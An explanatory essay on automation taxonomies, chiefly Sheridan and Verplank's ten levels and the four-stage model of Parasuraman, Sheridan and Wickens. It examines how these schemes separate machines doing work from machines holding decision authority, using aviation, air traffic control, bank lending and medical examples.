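# Automation taxonomies and decision authority: what levels and stages of automation show about who decides

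## Tasks, decisions and authority: the terms and the problem

Automation taxonomies classify systems by how they divide work between people and machines. They come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and engineers first used them in aviation, process control and remotely operated vehicles. Two taxonomies dominate the literature. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale that ranks systems by how much the computer does. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens added four stages of work, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

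Engineers usually consult an automation taxonomy to settle how much to automate, while managers, regulators and customers tend to want to know who decides. A machine that does more of the work often makes more of the decisions. But it can also do nearly all the work in a job without deciding anything, or determine every outcome while a person goes on doing the job much as before.

### What counts as automation

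Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, define automation as a device or system that fully or partly performs a function that a person once performed or conceivably could perform. A function is a piece of work required by the system, such as holding an altitude or checking an address. This broad definition includes machines that do only part of a function and work that no person ever did, such as comparing each new insurance claim with every earlier one.

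*Automation*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, defines the term more narrowly, as a device independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out. This arguably excludes software that drafts half a letter for a clerk to finish. The broader definition is more useful for questions of authority, because a machine can influence a decision well before it accomplishes anything independently.

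Both definitions are about carrying out a function, and neither covers who decides what to do. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short overview of the field, describes machines as performing tasks "for people" faster, more accurately and more efficiently. The phrase "for people" presupposes that the people remain in charge.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Anyone who designs a system of people and machines has to decide which will perform each function, a choice engineers call function allocation. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951). Ten psychologists wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning equipment for the following decades. They asked what people and machines each do better than the other, and their answer became known as the Fitts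 list.

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
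| Inductive reasoning (drawing general rules from cases) | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer William Rouse in calling this comparison allocation and describes two alternative rules. Under leftover allocation, the designer automates everything that can be automated and leaves the rest to people. Under economic allocation, the designer automates a function only where a machine costs less than an operator.

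Critics have attacked the list for decades. One complaint is that it produces fixed assignments, whereas in real systems functions pass back and forth between people and machines. In Inagaki's example, airline pilots usually steer both laterally and vertically at takeoff, may leave vertical steering to automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take back either one on the descent. No fixed assignment of those two functions would be practical. A deeper complaint concerns the "substitution myth", the critics' term for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing anything else. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated by designers. Parasuraman and his co-authors agree that automation changes what people do and can require new coordination from them.

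De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They think it is a good rough theory of what gets automated, since designers tend to automate tasks that machines perform better. They concede that some of its eleven statements have aged. For example, the list says people are better at inductive reasoning, but machine learning is a form of it. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and in 1962 Fitts called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading".

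The list would be a limited guide to authority even with better data on abilities. The chapter that contains it is partly about dividing responsibility between men and machines, but the entries compare their performance. People's better judgment is a reason to let them decide, but it does not establish that they do decide in any particular control room. Similarly, if machines came to judge better, that would not mean anyone had given them the decision.

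### Supervisory control

Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people could watch over automatic equipment for long. They cited experiments in which people on long, inactive watches grew bored and inattentive, and sometimes fell asleep. But as computers spread, operators went from controlling equipment by hand to directing and monitoring the automation that controlled it.

This arrangement is called human supervisory control. The operator controls the physical process through a computer rather than directly. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, trace the concept to Sheridan and Verplank. Engineers borrowed the term from management, where a supervisor gives instructions to staff, receives reports and adjusts the instructions. A pilot who enters a new altitude is a supervisor in this sense, because the pilot chooses where the aircraft should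 go and the autopilot moves the control surfaces.

Supervisory control is therefore the standard engineering case in which a machine takes over the work and a person still makes the decisions. How much control the person has over those decisions depends on what they know. Fitts and colleagues observed that a controller cannot take over intelligently in an emergency without an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before. A supervisor who has lost that picture still holds the post and can press the override, but has little basis for choosing when.

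### Task substitution and decision authority

Task substitution occurs when a machine does work that a person did or could have done, regardless of who decides what to do. Decision authority is the power to settle which action is taken.

Task substitution is familiar from labour economics. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) broke jobs down into tasks and argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later modelled firms that assign each task to labour or to capital. In these models, automation displaces workers from some tasks, while new tasks can give them work again. These economists aim to explain wages and employment, and their basic models treat a decision, if they include it at all, as one more task with a cost.

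A decision, in the 1951 report's serviceable definition, is a pilot's or controller's choice of one course of action from the alternatives open at the moment. Whoever or whatever settles that choice has authority over it, even if someone or something else gathers the facts or carries out the action. Authority can also be divided, because it consists of several separable rights, including the right to propose options, the right to veto one and the right to withdraw the whole delegation. A machine has authority only in the sense that its output in fact settles the choice. This does not make the machine answerable for the result, and a person will usually have chosen the rule it applies.

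The 1951 report contains an early proposal to move authority to a machine without moving the task. It says machines should monitor people, and it recommends equipment that would prevent anyone from breaking basic safety rules, for instance by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A controller would still assign every block but could not override the equipment when it blocked an unsafe assignment. The proposal changes neither column of the Fitts list, because no function passes from the controller to the machine.

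The FAA standard of 2003 takes nearly the opposite position. It requires that the user stay in command, and it advises against automation that can veto a user's action without leaving a means of override, except where the user has no time to decide. Its reasons are that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail. The 1951 report had argued that people make more errors than machines in many specific functions and that safety should not rest mainly on human alertness. Both documents were written for aviation, but they disagree over who should have final authority, and a record of who performs which function would not show that disagreement.

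Inagaki also asks who or what should decide when control of a function shifts during operation. If the computer decides, this may conflict with the principle that a human must remain the final authority over the automation. He thinks qualitative argument cannot settle the question and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

### A loan office, four ways

An invented example illustrates the distinction. A loan officer handles forty applications a week. For each one, she reads the file, weighs the applicant's income against existing debts, grants or refuses the loan, and types and signs the letter. The bank's rules leave the decision to her. The table lists four changes the bank might make.

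| Change | Who does the work | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A redesigned application form | The officer, as before | The officer's judgment |
| Software that types and files the letter | The officer reads and assesses; the software types and files | The officer's judgment |
| A credit score in each file, from which she never departs | The officer reads, assesses, types and signs | The score and its cut-off |
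| Online applications with automatic decisions | The software | The score and its cut-off |

The new form moves neither the task nor the authority. The typing software is plain task substitution. It might save the officer a day a week, and the bank might then employ fewer officers, but she would have refused the same applicants last year for the same reasons.

The credit score is the difficult case. Suppose a statistical model of past repayments scores each file, and the bank's guidance treats 600 as a pass. The rules still leave the decision to the officer, and her working day looks the same. But her manager queries every departure from the score, and departures count against her at the annual review, so she has stopped making them. In a typical week, she would have decided six of the forty applications differently if left to herself, but all six letters follow the score.

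The other thirty-four don't show who decides, because she and the score agree on them. The bank's records don't help much either, because they contain forty signatures and forty outcomes that match the score, and would look the same if she had agreed with it every time. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor would need her view of each file before she saw the score, or some evidence of what happens to an officer who goes against it.

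On the definition above, a task has moved here, because the model now assesses applicants and that was her job. But this does not explain the change in authority. In a second branch with the same model, cut-off and forty files, officers might depart from the score whenever they disagreed with it, and nobody would mind. The computer would do exactly as much work there, but the officers would decide the six disputed applications, which the score settles in the first branch.

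With online applications, the officer loses both the task and the authority. Software scores the applicant, compares the score with the cut-off of 600 and sends the letter, and no employee reads the file. A credit committee chose the cut-off, though, and can raise it or switch the system off. The same committee set the cut-off used in the branch, where the officer still signs. In both cases, the software is the means of transferring authority from an officer who judged each applicant to a committee that sets one rule for all of them.

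Any taxonomy of automation that records how much work the machine does will separate two of these four offices, the one with the typing software and the one with the fully automatic system. The office where the officer always follows the score is harder to identify, because the taxonomy would have to record what happens when she and the score disagree, as well as which of them performs each step.

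The main schemes were not designed to pass that test. Parasuraman and his co-authors intended theirs to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Their primary criterion was the effect on human performance, such as whether an operator is overloaded, loses track of the situation or loses skill. Reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions and actions were secondary. They did not set out to measure the operator's power relative to the machine or to the employer who installed it. Sheridan's (2011) *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* treats the level of automation and the authority to allocate functions as separate concepts. A paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University collects criticisms of such frameworks, including a related one. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge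 the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, this criticism is that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for what the system does.

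## The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank

The ten-level scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers knew about teleoperators, machines with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. They wrote the report at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most of its 188 pages deal with control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms and the performance of human operators, and the ten levels take up one table.

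In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and many seabed jobs varied too much for a fixed program, so no robot of the time could do them alone. Steering an arm by hand from a ship was also difficult, because the water was often murky and signals could arrive late. A modest computer could take over some of the work while the operator still did the planning. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers.

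### Sharing and trading control

Sheridan and his colleagues distinguished two ways for an operator and a computer to divide a job. The operator and computer share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when one hands the task over completely to the other, perhaps taking it back later.

Inagaki describes three ways a person and a computer can share a task. The computer can extend what the person can do, as power steering does for a driver. It can relieve the person of some effort, as a lane-keeping system does by nudging the steering wheel. Or the two can split the task, with the driver steering while the computer controls the speed.

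The operator and the computer traded control of an experimental arm at the MIT laboratory. The operator recorded the movements needed to take a nut off a bolt, then pressed a button to have the computer finish the job. Pulling on the control stick returned control to the operator at once. Inagaki describes a trade in combat aircraft that the computer starts. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. The operator decided when control of the MIT arm switched, but the computer decides in the aircraft, so knowing who is in control at a given moment doesn't tell us who may change that.

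### The ten levels

Most people cite a shortened list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table paraphrases it and shows what changes at each step.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person no longer has to think of the options |
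| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person sees only part of the set |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person no longer has to compare options |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The computer takes over the action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Silence now counts as consent |
| 7 | Acts, then must inform the person | The person can no longer stop the action beforehand |
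| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The person has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Asking no longer guarantees an answer |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The person has no part left |

Three things vary along the scale, although the levels are numbered as if they measured one. Levels 1 to 4 differ in who produces the options. Levels 5 to 7 differ in who may start the action, and levels 7 to 10 differ in what the computer tells the person about it.

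The scale combines three variables that can change independently. The computer may offer no options, all of them, a few or one. The person may start the action, or the computer may start it after approval, after a chance to veto, or on its own. The computer may report the action always, on request, at its own discretion or never. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the scale includes ten. Many of the other 54 would make no sense, but some are ordinary. A customer who schedules a bank transfer chooses the payee, amount and date without any suggestions. The computer then makes the payment unattended, and the customer finds out by checking the account. This combines level 1 for options with level 8 for information.

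Even the ten combinations on the scale are not all in common use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the list to software that helps people explore data through charts, and found only five of the levels, the highest being level 7. One system operated at more than one level because it had a module that offered a single suggestion alongside its other functions. A correctly assigned level may therefore describe only one function of a system.

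### Steps that save work and steps that transfer authority

Inagaki draws the line for authority between levels 5 and 6. The person remains the final authority up to level 5, but might not be from level 6 onward.

Suppose a computer monitors the valves in a pipeline. At level 4 it suggests closing a valve, and the operator decides whether to close it. At level 5 the computer closes the valve if the operator presses a button to approve. This saves the operator some work, but the valve stays open unless the operator agrees, so the step from 4 to 5 is task substitution. It may affect the decision indirectly, since accepting the suggestion now takes one press, while the operator must still carry out any other action by hand.

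The step from 5 to 6, by contrast, gives the computer almost no extra work, since it already chose the valve and closed it at level 5. But the step changes what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

The difference between approval and veto matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose the computer suggests 100 valve changes in a shift, and the operator has time to consider 70 and objects to 7 of those. Under approval, 63 changes go ahead. Under veto, 93 go ahead, including 30 that no person considered. If the operator would have objected to those 30 at the same rate, veto lets through three changes the operator would have refused, and approval holds back 27 the operator would have accepted.

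Designers can have good reasons to accept the time-limited veto of level 6. Inagaki reports computer simulations that he, Furukawa and Niwa made of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Of levels 5, 6 and 7, level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload.

Approval and veto are easy to confuse when reading a description of a system. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics* describes software that sorts documents into topics and proposes merging or splitting them. The user has some time to accept or decline, and the software makes the change if the user clicks "accept". The user has a right of approval if the proposal lapses when time runs out, but only a veto if the change then goes ahead.

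The steps below level 4 also affect authority, though less visibly. If the set of options at level 2 is complete, the person gives up only the work of drawing it up. At level 3 the computer decides which options to leave out, and the person can't choose one they don't know about. How much authority shifts to the computer depends on whether the person can easily ask for the omitted options.

At level 4 the person is formally free to ignore the suggestion, but suggestions differ in force. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the advice when they are definitely sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4 because the system cannot move the aircraft itself. A film recommendation that nobody need follow is also at level 4, and so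 are both branches of the bank in the earlier example, whether or not the officers ever depart from the credit score. Inagaki's line marks the point where the person loses the recognised right to the last word. The computer can gain effective control before that point without any change in level.

From level 7 upward, the computer acts before the person hears anything. The remaining levels don't affect the computer's choice, but they do affect whether anyone can correct it. An operator who never learns that a valve has closed can't reopen it. If the computer has cut a cable, telling the operator can't undo the cut, but it may lead the operator to switch the computer off before it cuts another.

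The scale does not cover setting the goal. The 2024 article *Human control of AI systems* lists five steps in the supervisor's role: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and teaching come before any of the ten levels applies. A person who did both might have decided nearly everything about a level 10 system except its individual actions.

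### What the shortened list left out

The original table gave more detail than the list of 2000, which replaced each row with a phrase about the computer. As Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank built their levels by assigning five functions to either the human or the computer: "gets" (obtains the options), "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells" (reports what is happening). The table had separate columns for the human and the computer to show who did what at each level.

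The shortened list dropped level 6's requirement that the human have enough time to stop the computer. In the original, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich reproduced in a 2018 article, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the shortened list, the human has "a restricted time to veto". A system that shows an operator a complicated plan and acts on it two seconds later meets the shortened description but not the original, because nobody can assess the plan in two seconds. For practical purposes, that operator is at level 7.

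The bottom of the scale changed as well. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) summarises the original level 1 as the human doing everything up to the point where the computer takes over to carry out the decision. In the 2000 list, the human at level 1 takes all decisions and actions. An autopilot that flies to an altitude chosen by the pilot fits the original description but has no obvious place in the 2000 list taken on its own. Yet this is supervisory control, the subject of the 1978 report. The 2000 paper dealt with this problem by rating action separately from decision in its four-stage model.

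At the top level, the original scale also let the computer decide whether to do the job at all. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) keeps this condition in its version of the scale, where the computer at level 10 makes and carries out the decision "if it feels it should". A pump that starts every hour regardless of what anyone wants lacks this power, because it cannot decide whether to start.

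That version also differs at level 5, where the computer offers a restricted set of alternatives along with its suggestion. The 2000 list includes only the suggestion. A person who can see the alternatives can more easily choose a different one, so two systems described as "level 5" may leave people with quite different choices, depending on which table the writer used.

### The dispute over a single line

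*Human control of AI systems* notes that organisations still use the levels to judge how advanced a system is. Sheridan was already uneasy about this in 2000, when he remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was blunter in 2012. Its report on autonomy, which Shneiderman also quotes, called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Developers who plan by levels may mistake a higher level for progress. They might count moving a weapon from level 5 to level 6 as an advance even if the weapon were no better at finding its target. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) started from the report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which attacked what they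 considered widespread misconceptions about autonomy.

Several of the same researchers had already proposed an alternative. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, observed that the existing approaches to cooperation between people and robots all relied on levels of autonomy, both as a benchmark for the machine and as the criterion for dividing tasks. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other. In later work they set out three requirements:

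- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and of the state of the task.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other well enough to rely on it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

Their method, interdependence analysis, breaks a job into tasks and lists the capacities each task requires. For each capacity, the designer then records who could supply it alone, who would need help and who could give that help. For example, an undersea vehicle closing a valve in murky water can grip and turn the valve unaided, but it sometimes mistakes a pipe fitting for a valve. The operator can tell them apart on the screen. The analysis would lead the designer to have the vehicle display what it is about to grip and let the operator correct its aim. Classifying the system as level 5 would not lead the designer to add these features, because an "approve"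 button with no picture also satisfies level 5.

This analysis is a better guide to design than a number, but it was not made to settle who makes the final decision. It shows that the operator can help identify the valve. If the operator and the vehicle still disagree, someone has to decide which prevails, and two systems with identical analyses could differ on that.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that on a single scale, designers can increase automation only by reducing human control. He proposes a separate axis for each, so that a system can be high on both.

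| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | His usual goal, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

He doesn't think every system belongs in the same place. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The pilots' manual did not mention it, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch to manual override. To prevent too much human control, he recommends devices that stop people from making dangerous mistakes. A jet's reverse thrusters, for instance, engage only when a gauge in the landing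 gear shows the aircraft is on the ground.

Shneiderman's criticism of the scale is partly unfair. The computer does more at each step from level 1 to level 5, but the person keeps the final say. The trade-off he describes starts at level 6.

Shneiderman's examples reveal a bigger gap in the scale. With the reverse thrusters, the pilot chooses the action and the machine can block it. None of the ten levels describes this, because wherever they include a check, the person checks what the computer proposes. The land mine fits the scale even less well. It does almost nothing, and its mechanism may be as simple as a mousetrap's, so a scale that ranked devices by how much work they do would put it near the bottom, even though no person decides when it goes off. Shneiderman's second axis does capture this, but his category of "human control" is broad. It can include a surgeon guiding each incision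 or a regional centre setting speed limits for thousands of cars, although the people in these cases hold very different powers.

Supporters of levels answered their critics in 2018, in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that opened with David Kaber's collection of criticisms. Besides the objection about responsibility, EE World lists complaints that some levels should never be used and that levels address the wrong design question. Kaber nevertheless wanted to improve the frameworks with better data on human performance, so that they could predict how people would perform at a given level. Mica Endsley argued that the level of automation remains key to designing autonomous systems, whatever else designers consider. Wickens defended levels and stages together as a simple model with experimental support. He had co-written a 2014 meta-analysis of 18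 experiments, which found that side effects such as poor performance after a failure increase with automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning were sceptical of Kaber's hopes for more data. They pointed out that Fitts and his colleagues had called for such a research programme in 1951. By 1985 Harold Price was complaining that methods for allocating functions still depended on large quantities of data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design.

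Some of the evidence for the defence comes from an experiment that Kaber and Endsley described in 1997. They used a different ten-level scale, which divides a job into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each function to the human, the computer or both. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving toward the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for the boxes they eliminated and penalties for those that got through. In some trials the automation failed three times and left them in manual control for a minute. In others the experimenters froze the screen to ask the students what was going on.

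The level of automation affected performance. Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementing their choices, and with fewer when it also helped generate options. They overlooked the most boxes under fully manual control. This supports Endsley's view that designers can't ignore the level.

But who selected the option made no significant difference to the students' scores, even though selection is the function closest to decision authority. Students did about as well when they chose as when the computer chose or when the two chose together. With only thirty students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The scale that Kaber and Endsley used doesn't order systems by authority either. At level 6 the human and the computer select together, while at level 7 the computer generates the options and the human alone selects.

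## The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives one number to a system that may do several kinds of work. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten levels but applied them only to the choice of an action. They added separate scales for the work before and after that choice.

The model grew out of research on air traffic control. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration asked a panel of experts to study how automation would affect controllers. Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit the panel's final report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The report used three scales of automation. The first covered gathering and combining information, the second covered choosing an action, and the third covered carrying it out. The third scale had only two levels, manual and automatic. The 2000 paper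 separated gathering information from analysing it, and gave the carrying out of actions a range of levels.

### The four stages

The stages follow a simplified account in which a person handles a task by taking in information, working out what it means, choosing what to do and doing it.

Information acquisition means sensing and recording data. A civil radar that scans the sky in a fixed pattern automates this stage at a low level, since it finds the aircraft but leaves the controller to judge which need attention. At a higher level, the computer might highlight an aircraft that could run into a problem. Highlighting keeps the raw data visible, whereas filtering selects certain items and may hide the rest from the controller.

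The 1998 report treated highlighting as a mild form of filtering. The 2000 paper was right to separate them, because they fail differently. A controller looking at the whole screen may still notice the right aircraft if the computer highlights the wrong one, but if the computer hides the right one, nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. Predictor displays in the cockpit, for example, show where a nearby aircraft is likely to go next. More advanced software combines several measurements into one. The National Research Council panel described software that takes the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, estimates the time until they meet, and converts it to a priority score. The controller learns more about the situation but gets no advice on what to do.

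Decision selection means choosing among possible actions, and the ten levels apply to this stage. A ground-proximity warning system is at level 4 because it recommends a single manoeuvre. Parasuraman and colleagues write that the human at this level "retains authority" to carry out the suggestion or choose something else. They put the automatic ground-collision avoidance of combat aircraft, which Inagaki also describes, at level 7. It could arguably be level 6, because a pilot who pulls up in time prevents the computer from taking over.

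Action implementation means carrying out the choice, and automation at this stage replaces the operator's hand or voice. When an aircraft crosses from one sector of airspace into another, its controller must transfer it to the next sector's controller. With an automated handoff, the controller presses one key and the computer completes the transfer. This is almost purely task substitution, because the controller still decides when to hand over the aircraft.

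### One system, four values

Each stage has its own level of automation, so the model describes a system by a profile of four levels. The table compares two invented systems, with each stage scored from 1 to 10.

| Stage | Air traffic workstation | Staff car park barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 9: radar and data links collect nearly everything | 2: a guard reads the number plate and types it in |
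| Information analysis | 8: software predicts which aircraft will come too close | 2: software looks for the number on a list |
| Decision selection | 1: the controller chooses an action unaided | 10: software admits or refuses the car, and the guard cannot overrule it |
| Action implementation | 6: the controller presses a key to send the instruction | 10: a motor raises the barrier |

Both systems average 6, but the controller makes every important decision at the workstation, while the guard at the barrier makes none, despite doing some of the work. A single score would hide this difference, which appears in the third row of the profile.

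The scores are rough. The National Research Council panel cautioned that its levels were qualitative and relative, and the 2000 paper has numbered levels only for decision selection. It describes a range from low to high for each of the other three stages, with examples.

Engineers who wanted to classify real equipment had to supply the missing levels. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes how Save and his colleagues did this for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. They analysed 26 automated functions in aircraft and control centres and gave each stage its own scale, with level zero for manual work. Above zero, acquisition and analysis each have five levels, decision selection has six and action implementation has eight.

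In their small sample, the aircraft functions mostly carried out actions, while the functions for controllers mostly gathered or analysed information. Save thinks this helps explain why people sometimes consider cockpits more automated than control centres. People tend to regard replacing a human action as the "real" automation, and they may overlook software that changes what a controller knows.

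Researchers who study human performance often combine stages and levels back into a single "degree of automation", which rises when automation reaches a higher level or a later stage. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simpler and more elaborate versions of a model built on this measure can address some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. The measure is less useful for questions of authority. It can't rank the workstation against the barrier, because the workstation has more automation in the early stages and the barrier has more in the later ones.

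### How a designer uses the model

Parasuraman and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing a level of automation for each of the four stages. The designer decides which stages of a function to automate, picks a provisional level for each, and evaluates how these choices would affect the people who use the system. This first evaluation covers mental workload, situation awareness (whether the operator still knows what is going on), skill loss, and complacency (the habit of no longer checking automation that is usually right).

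In a second round, the designer considers, among other things, how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of wrong decisions and actions would be. A companion paper by Parasuraman, *Designing automation for human use*, also lists how easily the new equipment fits with other systems. The designer can then revise the levels and go through the criteria again.

Suppose a designer is planning software to keep converging aircraft apart. Controllers can't keep up at peak hours without help, so level 1 is too low for decision selection. In simulations, they lose track of the traffic at level 6 and above, which leaves levels 2 to 5. The designer then finds that the software proposes an unsafe manoeuvre once in 500 cases, which at 200 cases a day means two every five days. At level 5, a tired controller could approve one by pressing a key, so the designer chooses level 4 and has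 the controller speak each instruction to the pilot.

The paper's abstract says the model provides "an objective basis" for such choices. This seems too strong, because the criteria often conflict. A higher level of automation may reduce workload but erode skill, and the procedure doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so two competent designers could follow it with the same data and choose different levels.

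The procedure at least discourages designers from assuming that more automation is better. Save compares tools that warn controllers, some minutes ahead, of possible conflicts between aircraft. Some check for a conflict only when the controller asks, usually before giving an instruction, while others raise an alert whenever they detect one. Automatic alerts helped more in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the software predicted their paths less accurately and raised more false alarms, so tools that checked only on request were the better compromise.

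### The advice for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues used the model to recommend levels of automation for future air traffic control. They favoured high levels for information acquisition and analysis if the equipment was reliable. For decision selection, they accepted high levels where the risk was low. Where the risk was high, they advised stopping at level 4, where the computer suggests an option. If designers did go further, people should keep some role in carrying out the action so that they could catch errors before they took effect.

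The National Research Council panel used two examples to explain what it meant by risk. Handing an aircraft to another controller has predictable results, so a computer could safely decide when to do it. Sending an instruction to an aircraft has less certain results, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly. The same controller handles both tasks, but the panel would have automated the two decisions to different levels.

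The National Research Council panel also advised that the controller carry out the choice by hand or voice when a computer narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one. A computer could send the instruction faster, but speaking it encourages the controller to review the computer's recommendation. The panel therefore wanted the controller to keep this task in order to protect the controller's decision, even though a designer concerned only with saving labour would automate it first.

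The same reasoning applied in the cockpit. Controllers were beginning to send instructions to aircraft as data, and these messages could technically load automatically into the flight management computer. The panel recommended that pilots actively choose to load any message affecting control of the aircraft. The 2000 paper describes a version that needs only one key press. This preserves the pilot's right of approval, although a pilot can press the key without reading the message.

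Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. If sensors detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the safety system lowers the control rods and shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Errors have serious consequences here too, but limiting the automation to level 4 would make an accident more likely.

A more recent plan in Europe divides the work by flight instead of by stage. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It has been preparing to fully automate control of simple, routine flights and leave complex ones to controllers. This broadly agrees with the advice to automate decisions where the risk is low. But the centre would have no single automation profile, because the profile could differ between two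 aircraft in the same airspace. Someone would also have to decide which flights count as simple, and therefore whether a controller or a computer makes the remaining decisions about each flight.

The 1998 report discusses authority separately from levels of automation, under its own heading. At the time, aviation planners were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and, in some versions, change course to avoid other aircraft without consulting anyone on the ground. The National Research Council panel recommended that authority remain on the ground, partly because dividing it among pilots, dispatchers and controllers could leave people unsure who had it. The panel wanted the people who were thought to have authority to be the ones who actually had it.

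Free flight and the ground-based alternative both relied on automation and could use much of the same equipment to detect conflicts, so a profile of that equipment would not show whether the pilot or the controller had the final say. The National Research Council panel also observed that losing authority to pilots might affect controllers in much the same way as losing it to automation, and might have the same implications for workstation design.

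### Why choosing an action requires values

A statistics program is doing analysis when it reports a range of likely values, and selecting a decision when it tells its user to reject a hypothesis. Analysis estimates what is true. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that selecting an action also requires assumptions, stated or unstated, about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

Wickens later illustrated this with software that recommends a treatment to a physician when the diagnosis is uncertain. The software has to weigh the downsides of unnecessary treatment against those of leaving a sick patient untreated, and it may not weigh them as the physician or the patient would. So the physician may think a recommendation is wrong even if the diagnosis behind it is right.

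Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p, an unnecessary treatment causes a loss U, a missed case causes a loss M, and there are no other losses. The expected loss is (1 − p) × U if the patient is treated and p × M if not. Treatment is the better choice if p is greater than U / (U + M).

Suppose the physician and the software both estimate the probability of disease, p, at 20%. The software's designers considered a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the software recommends treatment whenever p is above 10%. The physician considers it only three times as bad and would treat above 25%. The software therefore recommends treatment and the physician would withhold it, although they agree on the facts about the patient. A better test might end the disagreement by moving p below 10% or above 25%. If p stays between those thresholds, the decision depends on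 whether the designers' or the physician's values are used.

If the physician follows every recommendation, the designers' ratio of nine to one determines the treatment of all these patients. The designers may not have thought of it as a value judgment. The profile would still put decision selection at level 4, where the physician retains authority. That level correctly reflects the physician's formal right to refuse, but it leaves out the people who chose the ratio.

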